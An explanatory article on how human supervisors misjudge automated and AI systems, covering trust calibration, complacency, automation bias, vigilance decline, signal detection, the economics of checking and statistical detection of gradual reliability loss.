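# Human misjudgement of AI systems: underestimated risks and unnoticed slow failures

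## What does it mean to misjudge an automated system?

Automated systems fly airliners for most of a journey, screen bank payments for fraud, steer ships and, more recently, write software. Most have a supervisor, a person who monitors the system and steps in when it fails. The supervisor might be a pilot with the autopilot on, an operator in a control room, or a programmer reading code written by an AI agent. (An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, with little human input.) Human factors, the field of psychology and engineering concerned with how people work with machines, has studied this kind of monitoring since the 1940s.

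Much of that research starts from the worry that supervisors may stop checking a system that works well, because it gives them little reason to look. A fault that grows slowly, or one that arises between several systems that each seem fine, can then go unnoticed for a long time. People also make the opposite error and refuse automation that would have served them better than their own efforts. Determining which error someone has made, if any, requires a few concepts that everyday speech tends to blur.

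### Judging from a small sample

The reliability of an automated system is the share of cases in which it gives the right output. Supervisors can only infer it from a record of the system's performance, which is usually short.

Suppose a program sorts insurance claims, and its supervisor checks 50 of its decisions and finds them all correct. A program with a 5 per cent error rate would pass this check about 8 per cent of the time, and one with a 1 per cent error rate would pass about 60 per cent of the time. The result is therefore decent evidence that the error rate is below 5 per cent, but almost no evidence about whether it is below 1 per cent. In an office that handles 10,000 claims a month, a 1 per cent error rate means 100 wrong decisions a month.

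Even this calculation overstates what the supervisor can conclude, because it assumes that future claims will resemble the ones checked. A program can be right on 99 per cent of all claims but only 70 per cent of flood claims. If one claim in fifty concerns a flood, the supervisor's sample will contain about one flood claim, so the supervisor will probably not notice the weakness before a wet winter brings many more.

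A supervisor can judge a system by more than its record. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, sorts the evidence into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system has done so far. Process is how it works, and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for, and whether the present use falls within their intent. A supervisor who knows that the claims program learned from ten dry years has reason to doubt its decisions on flood claims before seeing any errors. According to Lee and See, trust based on performance alone is more fragile than trust based on several kinds of evidence. With a complicated system, though, performance is often the only evidence a supervisor can get.

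### Trust that fits the system, and trust that does not

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that somebody or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. They distinguish it from reliance, which is behaviour. The two usually go together, but an operator may trust a machine and have no time to switch it on, and a supervisor may distrust a program and still approve its output unchecked because forty more cases are waiting. A person's failure to check a system's output therefore doesn't necessarily show that they trusted it.

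Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do, and it tends to lead to misuse. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) uses "misuse" to mean over-reliance on automation. When trust falls short of what the system can do, the result is distrust, which tends to lead to disuse, the rejection of automation that would have helped. In Lee and See's example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In their example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected the automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

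The "in the case at hand" part of the definition is demanding, because a supervisor can have the right average level of trust and still be wrong in nearly every case. Lee and See therefore add two further properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When it is poor, a large change in what the system can do produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. The claims supervisor who trusts the program "about 99 per cent" has excellent calibration on average but no functional specificity, and will misjudge every flood claim. Someone whose trust follows only the long-run record has low temporal specificity, and will be late to notice that the system performed differently last month.

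### Not looking, deferring and tiring

When a supervisor misses a fault, people reach for the word "inattention". It covers at least three different things.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real chance of failure warrants. For example, a clerk might check every tenth invoice that an accounting program approves, then stop checking after a year without problems and miss an obvious overpayment. A system that fails once in a million cases needs fewer checks than one that fails once in a hundred, so checking less is not always a mistake. To judge whether the clerk is complacent, we need to know roughly how often the program fails and how much work a check takes.

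Automation bias means relying on an automated system's advice, or on its lack of an alert, instead of looking for evidence oneself. A driver sees a "road closed" sign but turns into the road anyway because he gives more weight to his navigation device's directions. Similarly, a doctor notices a faint shadow on an X-ray but passes the film as clear because the software has not marked it.

Complacency and bias overlap, and some researchers treat them as two aspects of one phenomenon. If a supervisor never opens the log because an alarm stayed quiet, either label fits. To distinguish them, it is useful to ask whether the contrary evidence ever reached the person. The clerk never had it, while the doctor had it and discounted it, so a change that helps one of them may not help the other.

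The vigilance decrement can occur without automation or misplaced trust. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a gradual decline in the ability to monitor the surroundings and detect rare but critical events. In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why the British air force's airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators had every reason to believe that submarines were there, but they had been watching a nearly empty screen for a long time. The paper compares vigilance to driving down a long, straight road with hardly any traffic, and distinguishes it from the busier sustained attention needed in a city at rush hour. Most supervision of reliable machines is like driving on the empty road, where little calls for a response.

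### Misses, false alarms and where to draw the line

A supervisor who judges whether each output is faulty can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. Reporting a real fault is a hit, and failing to report one is a miss. Reporting a fault that isn't there is a false alarm, and letting a sound output pass is a correct rejection. Signal detection theory, which psychologists adopted from radar research in the 1950s, explains how the four counts are related.

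The theory supposes that each output gives the observer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty outputs give more of it on average, but the two groups overlap: some sound outputs look odd and some faulty ones look fine. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, in units of their spread. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the observer speaks up. In the simplest version both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and the counts yield both quantities:

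- sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a higher c means a stricter criterion, so fewer reports, both correct and false.

Take an invented supervisor who goes through 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty.

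| Supervisor | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 30 | 20 | 19 | 931 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| With a stricter criterion | 20 | 30 | 5 | 945 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| With lower sensitivity | 20 | 30 | 58 | 892 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Fresh, but skipping a third of the outputs | 20 | 30 | 13 | 937 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Hits fall from 30 to 20 in each of the lower three rows, but for different reasons. One supervisor can tell good from bad as well as before but has become reluctant to raise an alarm. Another has lost some of that ability and raises three times as many false alarms. The last has lost none of it but was not looking part of the time.

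*Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) makes this criticism of vigilance studies, which have relied on the share of targets that people detect. That share alone cannot separate sensitivity from criterion. Counting false alarms helps only if the observer raises enough of them at the start of the watch for the number to fall noticeably. Otherwise, a stricter criterion is indistinguishable from weaker sensitivity. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, researchers were already reaching opposite conclusions in 1963 about which of the two changes over a long watch, and the dispute is still open. The review adds that a period of complete inattention would be hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. The bottom row of the table shows this pattern, with a lower d′ and a higher c than the top row, although the supervisor's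 standards and skill at spotting targets are the same in both.

A strict criterion may also be the right one. On the standard view, described in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, observers can adjust their criterion to the payoffs. Suppose a needless stop wastes one hour and a missed fault wastes nine. If an output has probability *p* of being faulty, passing it loses 9*p* hours on average and stopping it loses 1 − *p*. Stopping loses less time only when *p* is above 10 per cent. A supervisor who follows this rule perfectly will still miss faults as long as some faulty outputs look nearly normal.

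### Slow failures, silent failures and joint failures

How quickly a failure develops is separate from whether anything signals it. People often confuse the two and speak of "silent" decline as if gradual failures were always silent and sudden ones always announced.

Gradual degradation is a decline in performance over time that no single event marks as having begun. A silent failure is one that triggers no alarm or visible error, and it can be sudden. For example, a temperature sensor may freeze at noon and go on showing a normal 70 degrees. A gradual decline can also be visible, as when a phone displays how much of its battery's original capacity remains. Some declines are both gradual and silent. A fraud filter may catch a little less each month as thieves change their methods, and it raises no alarm because it classifies the fraud it misses as ordinary payments. Testing whether slowness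 itself makes failures harder to notice requires comparing slow and sudden failures that are equally silent.

Researchers can measure how well people notice a decline with a detection threshold, which is how large the decline must be before half of observers report it within a given time. For example, if reliability must fall by ten percentage points before half of a group of supervisors report the fall within an hour, the group's one-hour threshold is ten percentage points.

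Some of that threshold is nobody's fault. If the claims program's error rate doubles from 1 to 2 per cent while the supervisor checks 50 decisions a week, the share of weeks in which the supervisor finds no errors falls from about 61 per cent to about 36 per cent. However alert the supervisor is, one week's checks can't establish that the rate has changed, and even a perfect statistician with the same 50 files would have to wait for more. The human shortfall is any delay beyond the time that statistician would need.

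Other failures arise from the way systems interact. A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents or other automated systems whose actions affect one another. A coordination failure is a bad result that several systems produce together, even though each may be working as designed. In one warehouse, an ordering program buys more of any product whose shelf is running empty, and a storage program clears slow-selling products off the shelves to save space. Whenever the storage program clears a shelf, the ordering program treats the empty shelf as a shortage and buys more of a product that hardly anybody wants. The warehouse fills with unsold stock even though each program passes all its own tests.

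A supervisor with a separate reliability figure for each program could have perfectly calibrated trust in both and still be wrong about the warehouse. Such failures can happen in several ways, which need a separate treatment.

### Why a bad outcome does not prove a bad judgement

The supervisor in the earlier example rightly stops an output only when the chance of a fault is above 10 per cent. Suppose she passes a hundred outputs that each have an 8 per cent chance of a fault, and about eight turn out to be faulty. If one of the eight does serious damage, an inquiry will find that she saw signs of a fault and let the output through. That finding will be true, but her decision was still the best one available, given the weight she was told to put on each kind of error.

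Investigators find this hard to accept because of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overrate how foreseeable it was. They know which of the thousand readings mattered, but the supervisor had to consider all of them, most of them harmless and several odder than the one that mattered. It is fairer to ask what a perfect observer would have done with the same display, the same amount of time and the same consequences for error. If that observer would also have missed the fault, the problem was what the display showed or how small the sample was. If the observer would have caught it, a human lapse is a real possibility, though the cause could have been complacency, deference to the machine, fatigue or an employer who rewarded speed.

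A good outcome does not prove good judgement either. A clerk who opens no invoices during a year when the program happens to make no mistakes may have judged it just as poorly as a colleague whose program failed. Accident files include only the colleague's case, so they can show how supervisors come to miss things but not how often supervisors misjudge the systems they watch.

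## Why do people stop checking a machine that works?

Accident files can't show how common complacency is, so psychologists have looked for it in the laboratory, where they can make automation fail on purpose and see who notices. Most of these experiments test some version of an argument about industrial control rooms from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, including the job of watching the machine, which people do badly.

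### The job that automation leaves

According to Bainbridge, studies of vigilance show that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms. But somebody has to notice when the alarm system breaks, and operators don't watch equipment closely if it has worked acceptably for a long time. A classic remedy is to make them log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

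Inattention is only part of the problem, because even an operator whose attention never wavered would face what Bainbridge called an impossible task. A plant's owners install a computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can't check in real time whether it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make those decisions, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to approve them.

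An operator who does notice a fault may have to take over with skills that have faded from lack of use. Bainbridge described manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from a failing computer doesn't get that time to prepare. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human help, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

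Bainbridge offered an argument rather than an experiment. The easiest part of her argument to test is the half-hour limit, which turned out to be overstated.

### Complacency in a flight simulator

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran the best-known test of complacency, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). They had 40 people work through four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

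After about 20 minutes, the people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than the people whose automation varied in reliability. General tiredness can't explain the gap, since everyone had been working for the same length of time. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well whether the reliability was constant or variable.

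The main result of this experiment was that people grew worse at monitoring a machine whose performance didn't change. People often cite it as proof that we watch better machines less, but the constant condition included automation with low reliability, so the experiment didn't quite test that. May, Molloy and Parasuraman tested the level of reliability more directly in the same year. Their participants caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people who monitored without any automation.

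These experiments are also limited because their automation failed many times in a short session, whereas a real autopilot may work for years between serious faults. Seeing a failure every few minutes reminds participants to keep checking, a reminder that pilots don't get. The experiments could therefore understate complacency. They could also measure something else, because coping with an obviously unreliable machine differs from noticing the only failure in one's career.

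Molloy and Parasuraman responded in 1996 with an experiment in which the automation failed only once. People were more likely to miss the failure if they had other tasks to do, and if it came late in the session. Bailey and Scerbo's *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (2007) describes two studies in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. One test was whether they would notice a single failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. Monitoring also got worse as participants gained experience with the system and when the monitoring task was more demanding.

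Trust rose with reliability in both studies while monitoring declined. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation on the same questions, adds that participants who reported more trust and confidence were also poorer monitors. Trust may have caused the neglect, but the correlation would look the same if neglect sustained the trust, since people who have stopped looking see fewer failures and so have fewer reasons to lose trust.

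### The study that found little complacency

Four years before the flight-simulator experiment, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) of the US Federal Aviation Administration looked for a similar effect and mostly failed to find it. For *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, they asked 40 students to watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to report any two at the same altitude on the same path. Half of the students had a computer aid that pointed out such pairs, and they were told that it would probably miss a few. It missed two of the 24 pairs, one about a quarter of an hour in and one near the end, so it was about 92 per cent reliable.

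Between them, the 20 students with the aid had 40 chances to catch a pair that it missed, and they caught 35. The students without an aid caught 36 of the same 40. The detection times are more interesting:

| Average time to notice the pair | First pair the aid missed | Last pair the aid missed |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the aid | 28 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Students without it | 14 seconds | 24 seconds |

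Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aided students to fall further behind as the session went on. Instead, the aided students took twice as long as the others on the first failure, and the gap then closed because the unaided students slowed down. Two hours of searching by hand seem to have tired the unaided students until they were about as slow as those who had relied on a computer.

This is only weak evidence against complacency. All the misses came in the last half hour, when 15 of the 20 aided students caught the pair, compared with 16 of the 20 unaided ones. With groups that small, the true gap could still be 25 percentage points. The aided students also had to watch for another kind of fault, in which three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, so they kept looking at the altitude figures that would reveal a missed pair. And they had no steering or fuel to manage. In the later study,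 people who had nothing else to do also monitored well.

The results for the Xs count against Bainbridge's half-hour limit. The students missed no Xs and were no slower to spot them at the end of two hours than at the start. People can evidently watch a fairly quiet screen for much longer than half an hour if the signal is obvious.

### Where the attention goes

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey proposed that complacency and automation bias both result largely from how people divide their attention. When someone has several jobs to do, their attention drifts towards the manual ones, because those soon go wrong without it and the automated one usually doesn't. On this account complacency needn't involve laziness or a belief that the machine is perfect. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't cure it.

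This fits the flight simulator, where the problem disappeared when the other tasks were removed, and it also fits the record from real cockpits. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of complacency research, describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents from a US aviation safety database. The major problem was failure to monitor, most often because of distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common category.

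The experiments so far infer a lack of checking from missed failures, but this inference can be wrong because a person can look and still miss a failure. Manzey's group in Berlin recorded checking directly. Their participants supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnoses faults. The readings needed to confirm a diagnosis stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, so the researchers can see which ones each person opened. Most diagnoses take two to four readings to confirm.

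*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises earlier experiments of this kind. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 per cent of participants followed it in one experiment and 75 per cent in another. Most of those who followed it had not opened all the readings they needed. The tendency was stronger among people who had never seen the aid fail.

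Some participants opened the readings and followed the wrong diagnosis anyway. Manzey and colleagues suggest two explanations, based on their later experiment. A participant may notice the contradiction and discount it, or may look at the contradictory figure without taking it in, much like Bainbridge's operator filling in the log. An employer who tries to ensure oversight by counting clicks or signatures would not detect that someone had looked without taking the figure in.

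People also differ in how prone they are to this. Gawron describes a 2001 experiment by Prinzel and colleagues, in which 40 students filled in a questionnaire on "complacency potential" and then monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks. Those with high scores monitored worse and were also worse at one of the *manual* tasks. Complacency scores correlated strongly (about 0.7) with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs. Perhaps the complacency questionnaire partly measures absent-mindedness, which would again make attention more important than trust.

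### More automation, harder falls

If attention drifts away from whatever the machine handles, giving the machine more to do should make its failures worse. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021), the psychologist Christopher Wickens compares this to felling trees, since a taller tree falls harder. The tree's height stands for the degree of automation. A collision-avoidance aid, for example, could show a pilot all the nearby aircraft, pick out the most dangerous one, suggest "climb or turn left", or order a climb. Each step takes over more of the pilot's work. Wickens claims that each step improves performance while the aid is right and damages it when the aid is wrong, particularly the first time this happens.

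A meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Manzey and Li found both halves of this pattern across studies that varied the degree of automation. Wickens also describes an experiment in which participants moved a simulated NASA robotic arm past hazards to a target. They steered by hand, steered by hand with an orange line marking the correct path, or let an autopilot follow the line. They practised for hours and then completed six trials in which the automation worked perfectly. On the seventh trial, the system received the wrong coordinates and the line led into a table. The autopilot had produced the best results on the routine trials but produced the worst on this one. The line alone had helped slightly less on the routine trials and did little harm when it was wrong.

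Part of that result comes from how the two systems work, though. An autopilot with the wrong coordinates drives the arm towards the table until somebody stops it, but when the system only shows a line on the screen, the arm goes there only if somebody steers it. A person who watched both equally closely could therefore still do worse with the autopilot.

The usual explanation is that higher automation reduces people's situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what is going on. Wickens concedes that this effect was weak in the meta-analysis, and that a correlation wouldn't prove it was the cause. An experiment with 48 people who had air traffic control experience provides better support. They used an aid that recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. After a run of perfect advice, it recommended one that would send an aircraft into the path of another. Participants who also had a side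 view of the aircraft's altitudes coped much better with this first failure and knew more about the traffic when asked.

The Berlin experiments only partly support Wickens. Manzey and colleagues gave 56 engineering students either no aid or one of three, ranging from an aid that only diagnosed faults to one that also carried out the repair once the student approved it. Students who used the most automated aid had trouble when they had to return to manual control. But complacency and automation bias appeared with all three aids and were no worse with the more automated ones. An earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues found more cross-checking with the most automated aid, although differences in time pressure and practice make that result hard to interpret. There is fair evidence that people who hand over more work find it harder to take back, but it is much less clear whether they also check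 less.

### When not checking is the right decision

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki challenged the assumption behind all of this, that the people in these experiments should have checked more. They argued that a missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because even someone who checks each instrument as often as they should will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one fails. Researchers need to work out how often an ideal monitor would have looked before they call anybody complacent.

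A simple rule shows what is at stake. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of the check. A check pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the supervisor of the insurance-claims program catches 80 per cent of the errors in the claims she checks, each error costs the insurer $500, and each check costs $2 of her time. If *p* is the chance that a claim contains an error, a check saves *p* × $400 on average, so checking costs more than it saves when *p* is below 0.005, or one error in 200 claims.

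| Error rate | Average saving from a check | Saving minus the $2 cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20.00 | $18.00 |
| 2% | $8.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.5% | $2.00 | $0.00 |
| 0.1% | $0.40 | −$1.60 |

At an error rate of 0.4 per cent, 10,000 claims a month contain 40 errors, which cost $20,000. Checking every claim would also cost $20,000 but would catch only 32 of the errors, saving $16,000. A supervisor who skips the checks and lets all 40 errors through is therefore doing her job well, however bad any one of them looks afterwards.

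The answer depends heavily on *L*. If an error costs $5 million, as it easily could in aviation, a $2 check is worthwhile until the error rate falls below one in two million. The answer also depends on *d*. If a long run of correct outputs makes the supervisor less attentive, so that she catches only 40 per cent of errors, the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile doubles to 1 per cent, and it becomes reasonable for her to check even less.

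On this view, the flight-simulator results look less like a human failing. Checking the automation mainly took participants' attention away from steering. When they had no steering to do, they lost almost nothing by checking, and they checked well. When the automation's reliability kept changing, they had good reason to keep checking, and they did. The rational account predicts these findings about as well as the attention account does, and the two are compatible, since shifting attention may be how people limit their checking.

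But it can't explain everything. Someone who opens a reading and doesn't take it in has made the effort to check without learning anything. And people don't always adjust when a machine gets worse. Gawron describes experiments by Victor Riley in which participants could hand a simple sorting task to an automated system, and they used it no less after it had failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third of them kept using the automation throughout the period in which it was failing. Manzey and colleagues, however, found that a failure affected their participants more strongly than a run of good performance did.

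### The error rate that only checking reveals

A bigger problem with the rule is that it takes *p* as given. Some errors come to light by themselves. A customer whose valid claim the program rejects will probably complain, but one who receives too much money probably won't. For errors that nobody reports, the supervisor has to estimate *p* from her own checks.

She needs about 750 checks in a row without finding an error to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 0.5 per cent. She does them and then stops, following the rule. A year later the insurer redesigns its claim form, and the program's error rate rises to 3 per cent. A $2 check would now save $12 on average, and the errors cost $150,000 a month. Her estimate still rests on the same 750 claims, so she doesn't know the rate has risen, and not checking is the right decision given what she knows.

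She could have avoided this by continuing to check 100 random claims a month. At the old error rate of, say, 0.4 per cent, she would find about one error every three months. At 3 per cent she would find two or three a month, with a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one in the first month. Under the rule, these checks aren't worth doing while the program is working well, because they cost $200 a month and save only $160. But the rule covers only what a check saves on the claim being checked, not the value of what she learns about the next 10,000. The net cost of $40 a month is small compared with the $150,000 problem the checks could reveal.

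So an ideal monitor checks a machine less and less as it proves itself, but stops altogether only if she is sure that nothing will change. Moray and Inagaki's defence of the unwatchful operator can therefore justify infrequent checks, but it can seldom justify not checking at all.

### Why vigilance gets dearer

The supervisor in this example weighs her effort against the insurer's losses as if both were hers. In most workplaces the employer bears the loss and the supervisor makes the effort, so the employer has to reward her for checking. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, showed in 2025 that this can get more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

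*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) gives a more general version. A worker receives an AI system's output, which is wrong with probability *p*. A worker who puts in effort *e* catches an error with probability *q*(*e*), so the final output is wrong with probability *p* × (1 − *q*(*e*)). The effort places a burden *c*(*e*) on the worker, and each additional unit of effort adds more burden than the last. A worker who puts in no effort hands in the AI system's output unchanged.

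Now suppose that the employer can see only whether the final output is right, and pays a bonus *B* if it is. A little more effort raises the worker's chance of the bonus by *p* × *q*′(*e*), where *q*′(*e*) is the rate at which effort improves the chance of catching an error. The worker adds effort until the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

*B* × *p* × *q*′(*e*) = *c*′(*e*), and therefore *B* = *c*′(*e*) / (*p* × *q*′(*e*))

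The employer has to raise *B* without limit to keep effort at the same level as *p* shrinks towards zero. In the insurance example, the bonus needed to make a $2 check worthwhile for the supervisor is $50 per claim at an error rate of 5 per cent, $500 at 0.5 per cent and $2,500 at 0.1 per cent. She would collect it on nearly every claim, including the vast majority where the program was right and her check made no difference.

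Fines would be much cheaper for the employer. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a $2,500 fine for each missed error gives the same incentive and would cost a careful supervisor only 50 cents per claim on average. But she misses one error in five even when she checks, and few people would accept a job in which an honest miss costs them $2,500. When errors are this rare, the people who check can't afford a fine large enough to motivate checking.

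A Wharton summary of Bastani and Cachon's research lists what a rational employer might do instead: hold back on advanced AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a *less* reliable system that keeps people engaged. The less reliable system can let fewer errors through. If a supervisor checks every decision made by a claims program with a 2 per cent error rate, errors remain in 0.4 per cent of claims, compared with 0.5 per cent for an unchecked program with a 0.5 per cent error rate. The unchecked program is still cheaper overall, at $2.50 per claim against $4, because it saves the cost of the checks. An employer should prefer the less reliable program only if an error does more harm than the $500 assumed here.

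The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. If the supervisor knows that the program gets 30 per cent of flood claims wrong, a $2 check on a flood claim saves $120 on average, and she needs little persuasion to check. The summary is less convincing when it asserts that professional norms can't sustain attention by themselves. That may be true, but the formula above can't test the claim, because it has no term for norms or for accountability to a manager.

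The formula also assumes that the worker knows *p*, but her effort depends on what she believes the error rate to be. In the insurance example, if the program is wrong 1 per cent of the time but the supervisor believes the figure is 0.1 per cent, she will want a bonus of $2,500 to check, although $250 would be enough if she knew the true rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how such misperceptions affect effort as AI becomes more capable.

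## Is a gradual decline harder to notice than a sudden failure?

A supervisor who knows a machine's error rate today may be wrong about it next year, because machines change. After a sudden collapse, the supervisor soon notices the mistake because so many outputs are bad. A slow decline seems much easier to miss. But even a perfect observer would need time to detect one, and we need to know how much time before we can judge whether supervisors are slow.

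### The fastest possible alarm

The usual benchmark for detecting a change is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. *Optimality of the CUSUM Procedure in Continuous Time* (Moustakides, 2004) traces it to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. According to TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection*, no procedure with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter expected detection delay in the worst case.

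Suppose an automated aid has been right in 90 per cent of cases. Its supervisor learns the truth about every case and wants to know whether reliability has dropped to 80 per cent. The test goes as follows:

1. Score each case by how much likelier its result would be at 80 per cent than at 90. An error is twice as likely, so it scores ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.69. A correct output is slightly less likely, so it scores ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.12.
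2. Add the score to a running total. Whenever the total drops below zero, set it back to zero.
3. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a threshold, here 4.6.

The threshold is roughly the natural logarithm of 100, so when the alarm goes off, the results since the total was last zero are about 100 times more likely if reliability has fallen to 80 per cent than if it is still 90 per cent. Seven errors in a row would trigger the alarm, but the total usually climbs slowly through a mix of errors and correct outputs.

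Resetting the total to zero stops earlier good results from offsetting later bad ones. A supervisor who goes by the lifetime average lacks this protection. If the aid handles 10,000 cases at 90 per cent and then 100 at 80 per cent, its lifetime average falls by only a tenth of a percentage point.

*Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a tutorial on the mathematics, derives a simple approximation for the delay, which becomes accurate as the threshold gets higher:

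delay ≈ threshold ÷ average evidence per case

If the error rate rises from *e*₀ to *e*₁, the average evidence per case is

*e*₁ ln(*e*₁/*e*₀) + (1 − *e*₁) ln[(1 − *e*₁)/(1 − *e*₀)]

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. With a threshold of 4.6, it gives these delays:

| Reliability falls from 90% to | Score for an error | Score for a correct output | Average evidence per case | Cases until the alarm |
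|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | +0.41 | −0.06 | 0.012 | 376 |
| 80% | +0.69 | −0.12 | 0.044 | 104 |
| 50% | +1.61 | −0.59 | 0.511 | 9 |

The figures are rough and somewhat overstate the wait for the smallest fall, but they reliably show that halving the size of a fall makes the wait almost four times as long.

The delays get much longer when a machine is rarely wrong, which is also when people are most inclined to trust it. If the insurance-claims program's error rate doubles from 1 to 2 per cent, the same test needs about 1,175 cases. A supervisor who checks 50 claims a week would need more than five months to check that many. She could halve the delay by halving the threshold, but she would get more than ten times as many false alarms.

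### Why a slope takes longer than a step

These delays assume that reliability drops all at once. If the aid instead lost the same ten points evenly over 1,000 cases, the early cases would provide almost no evidence of the decline, because the evidence in each case grows roughly with the square of the loss so far. By the same calculation, a perfect observer who knew what kind of decline to expect would detect it after about 660 cases, when the aid had lost 6.6 points, compared with 104 cases after a sudden ten-point drop.

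The aid is only slightly worse than before during most of those 660 cases, which limits the harm from the longer delay. It still makes about 22 extra errors before the alarm, compared with about ten after the sudden drop. A gradual decline is therefore harder to detect, and in this example it leads to more errors, even if nobody's attention wanders.

People could easily do worse than this. Someone who compares each week with the week before, instead of with a fixed starting point, may never notice the decline. If the 1,000 cases take 20 weeks, reliability falls by half a point a week, which is too small a difference to detect from 50 cases. Ethical standards may slip in a similar way. Some automated systems also compensate for a developing fault, so their output doesn't decline until late. Experiments are needed to show whether people actually do worse than the arithmetic requires.

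### People who knew what to look for

The experiment that comes closest to measuring this used a simulated factory job. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed its data, which some of them had already published, in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid, and each completed 12 scenarios. A training phase, usually of 60 trials, showed them the aid's reliability, which was either 75 or 90 per cent. Over the next 100 trials, its reliability was either unchanged or five or ten percentage points lower, and no alert announced a change. The participants verified individual outputs and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that the aid had become worse than in training.

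Tan and colleagues calculated detection thresholds, the loss of reliability needed for a 50 per cent chance that a participant had reported a failure by a given trial. After 100 trials, the threshold was 2.52 percentage points for an aid that started at 75 per cent reliability and 4.59 points for one that started at 90 per cent. Taken at face value, people who were used to the better aid needed nearly twice as large a decline before they reported a failure. After 20 trials, the threshold was instead higher for the 75 per cent aid, at 18 points against 16, but those figures aren't very reliable. The experiment included no loss greater than ten points, and the margins of error for the two starting levels overlapped.

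The 100-trial thresholds need some care too, because people sometimes pressed the button when nothing had changed. The chance of this follows from the published intercepts, the log-odds of a report at zero loss. They are −0.788 for the 75 per cent aid and −2.359 for the 90 per cent aid:

- 75 per cent aid: 1 / (1 + e^0.788) ≈ 31 per cent
- 90 per cent aid: 1 / (1 + e^2.359) ≈ 9 per cent

A typical participant with the less reliable aid had a 31 per cent chance of reporting a decline that hadn't happened. The threshold of 2.52 points is the loss needed to raise the chance of reporting a decline from 31 to 50 per cent. Much of this group's apparent advantage in noticing declines therefore comes from their readiness to report one.

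Signal detection theory can separate how readily people report a decline from how well they detect one. For a five-point loss, the fitted curves give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.0 with the 75 per cent aid and 1.5 with the 90 per cent aid. The criterion (c) rises from about 0.0 to 0.6. So people who had started with the better aid were better at detecting a decline, but they also needed more evidence before they reported one.

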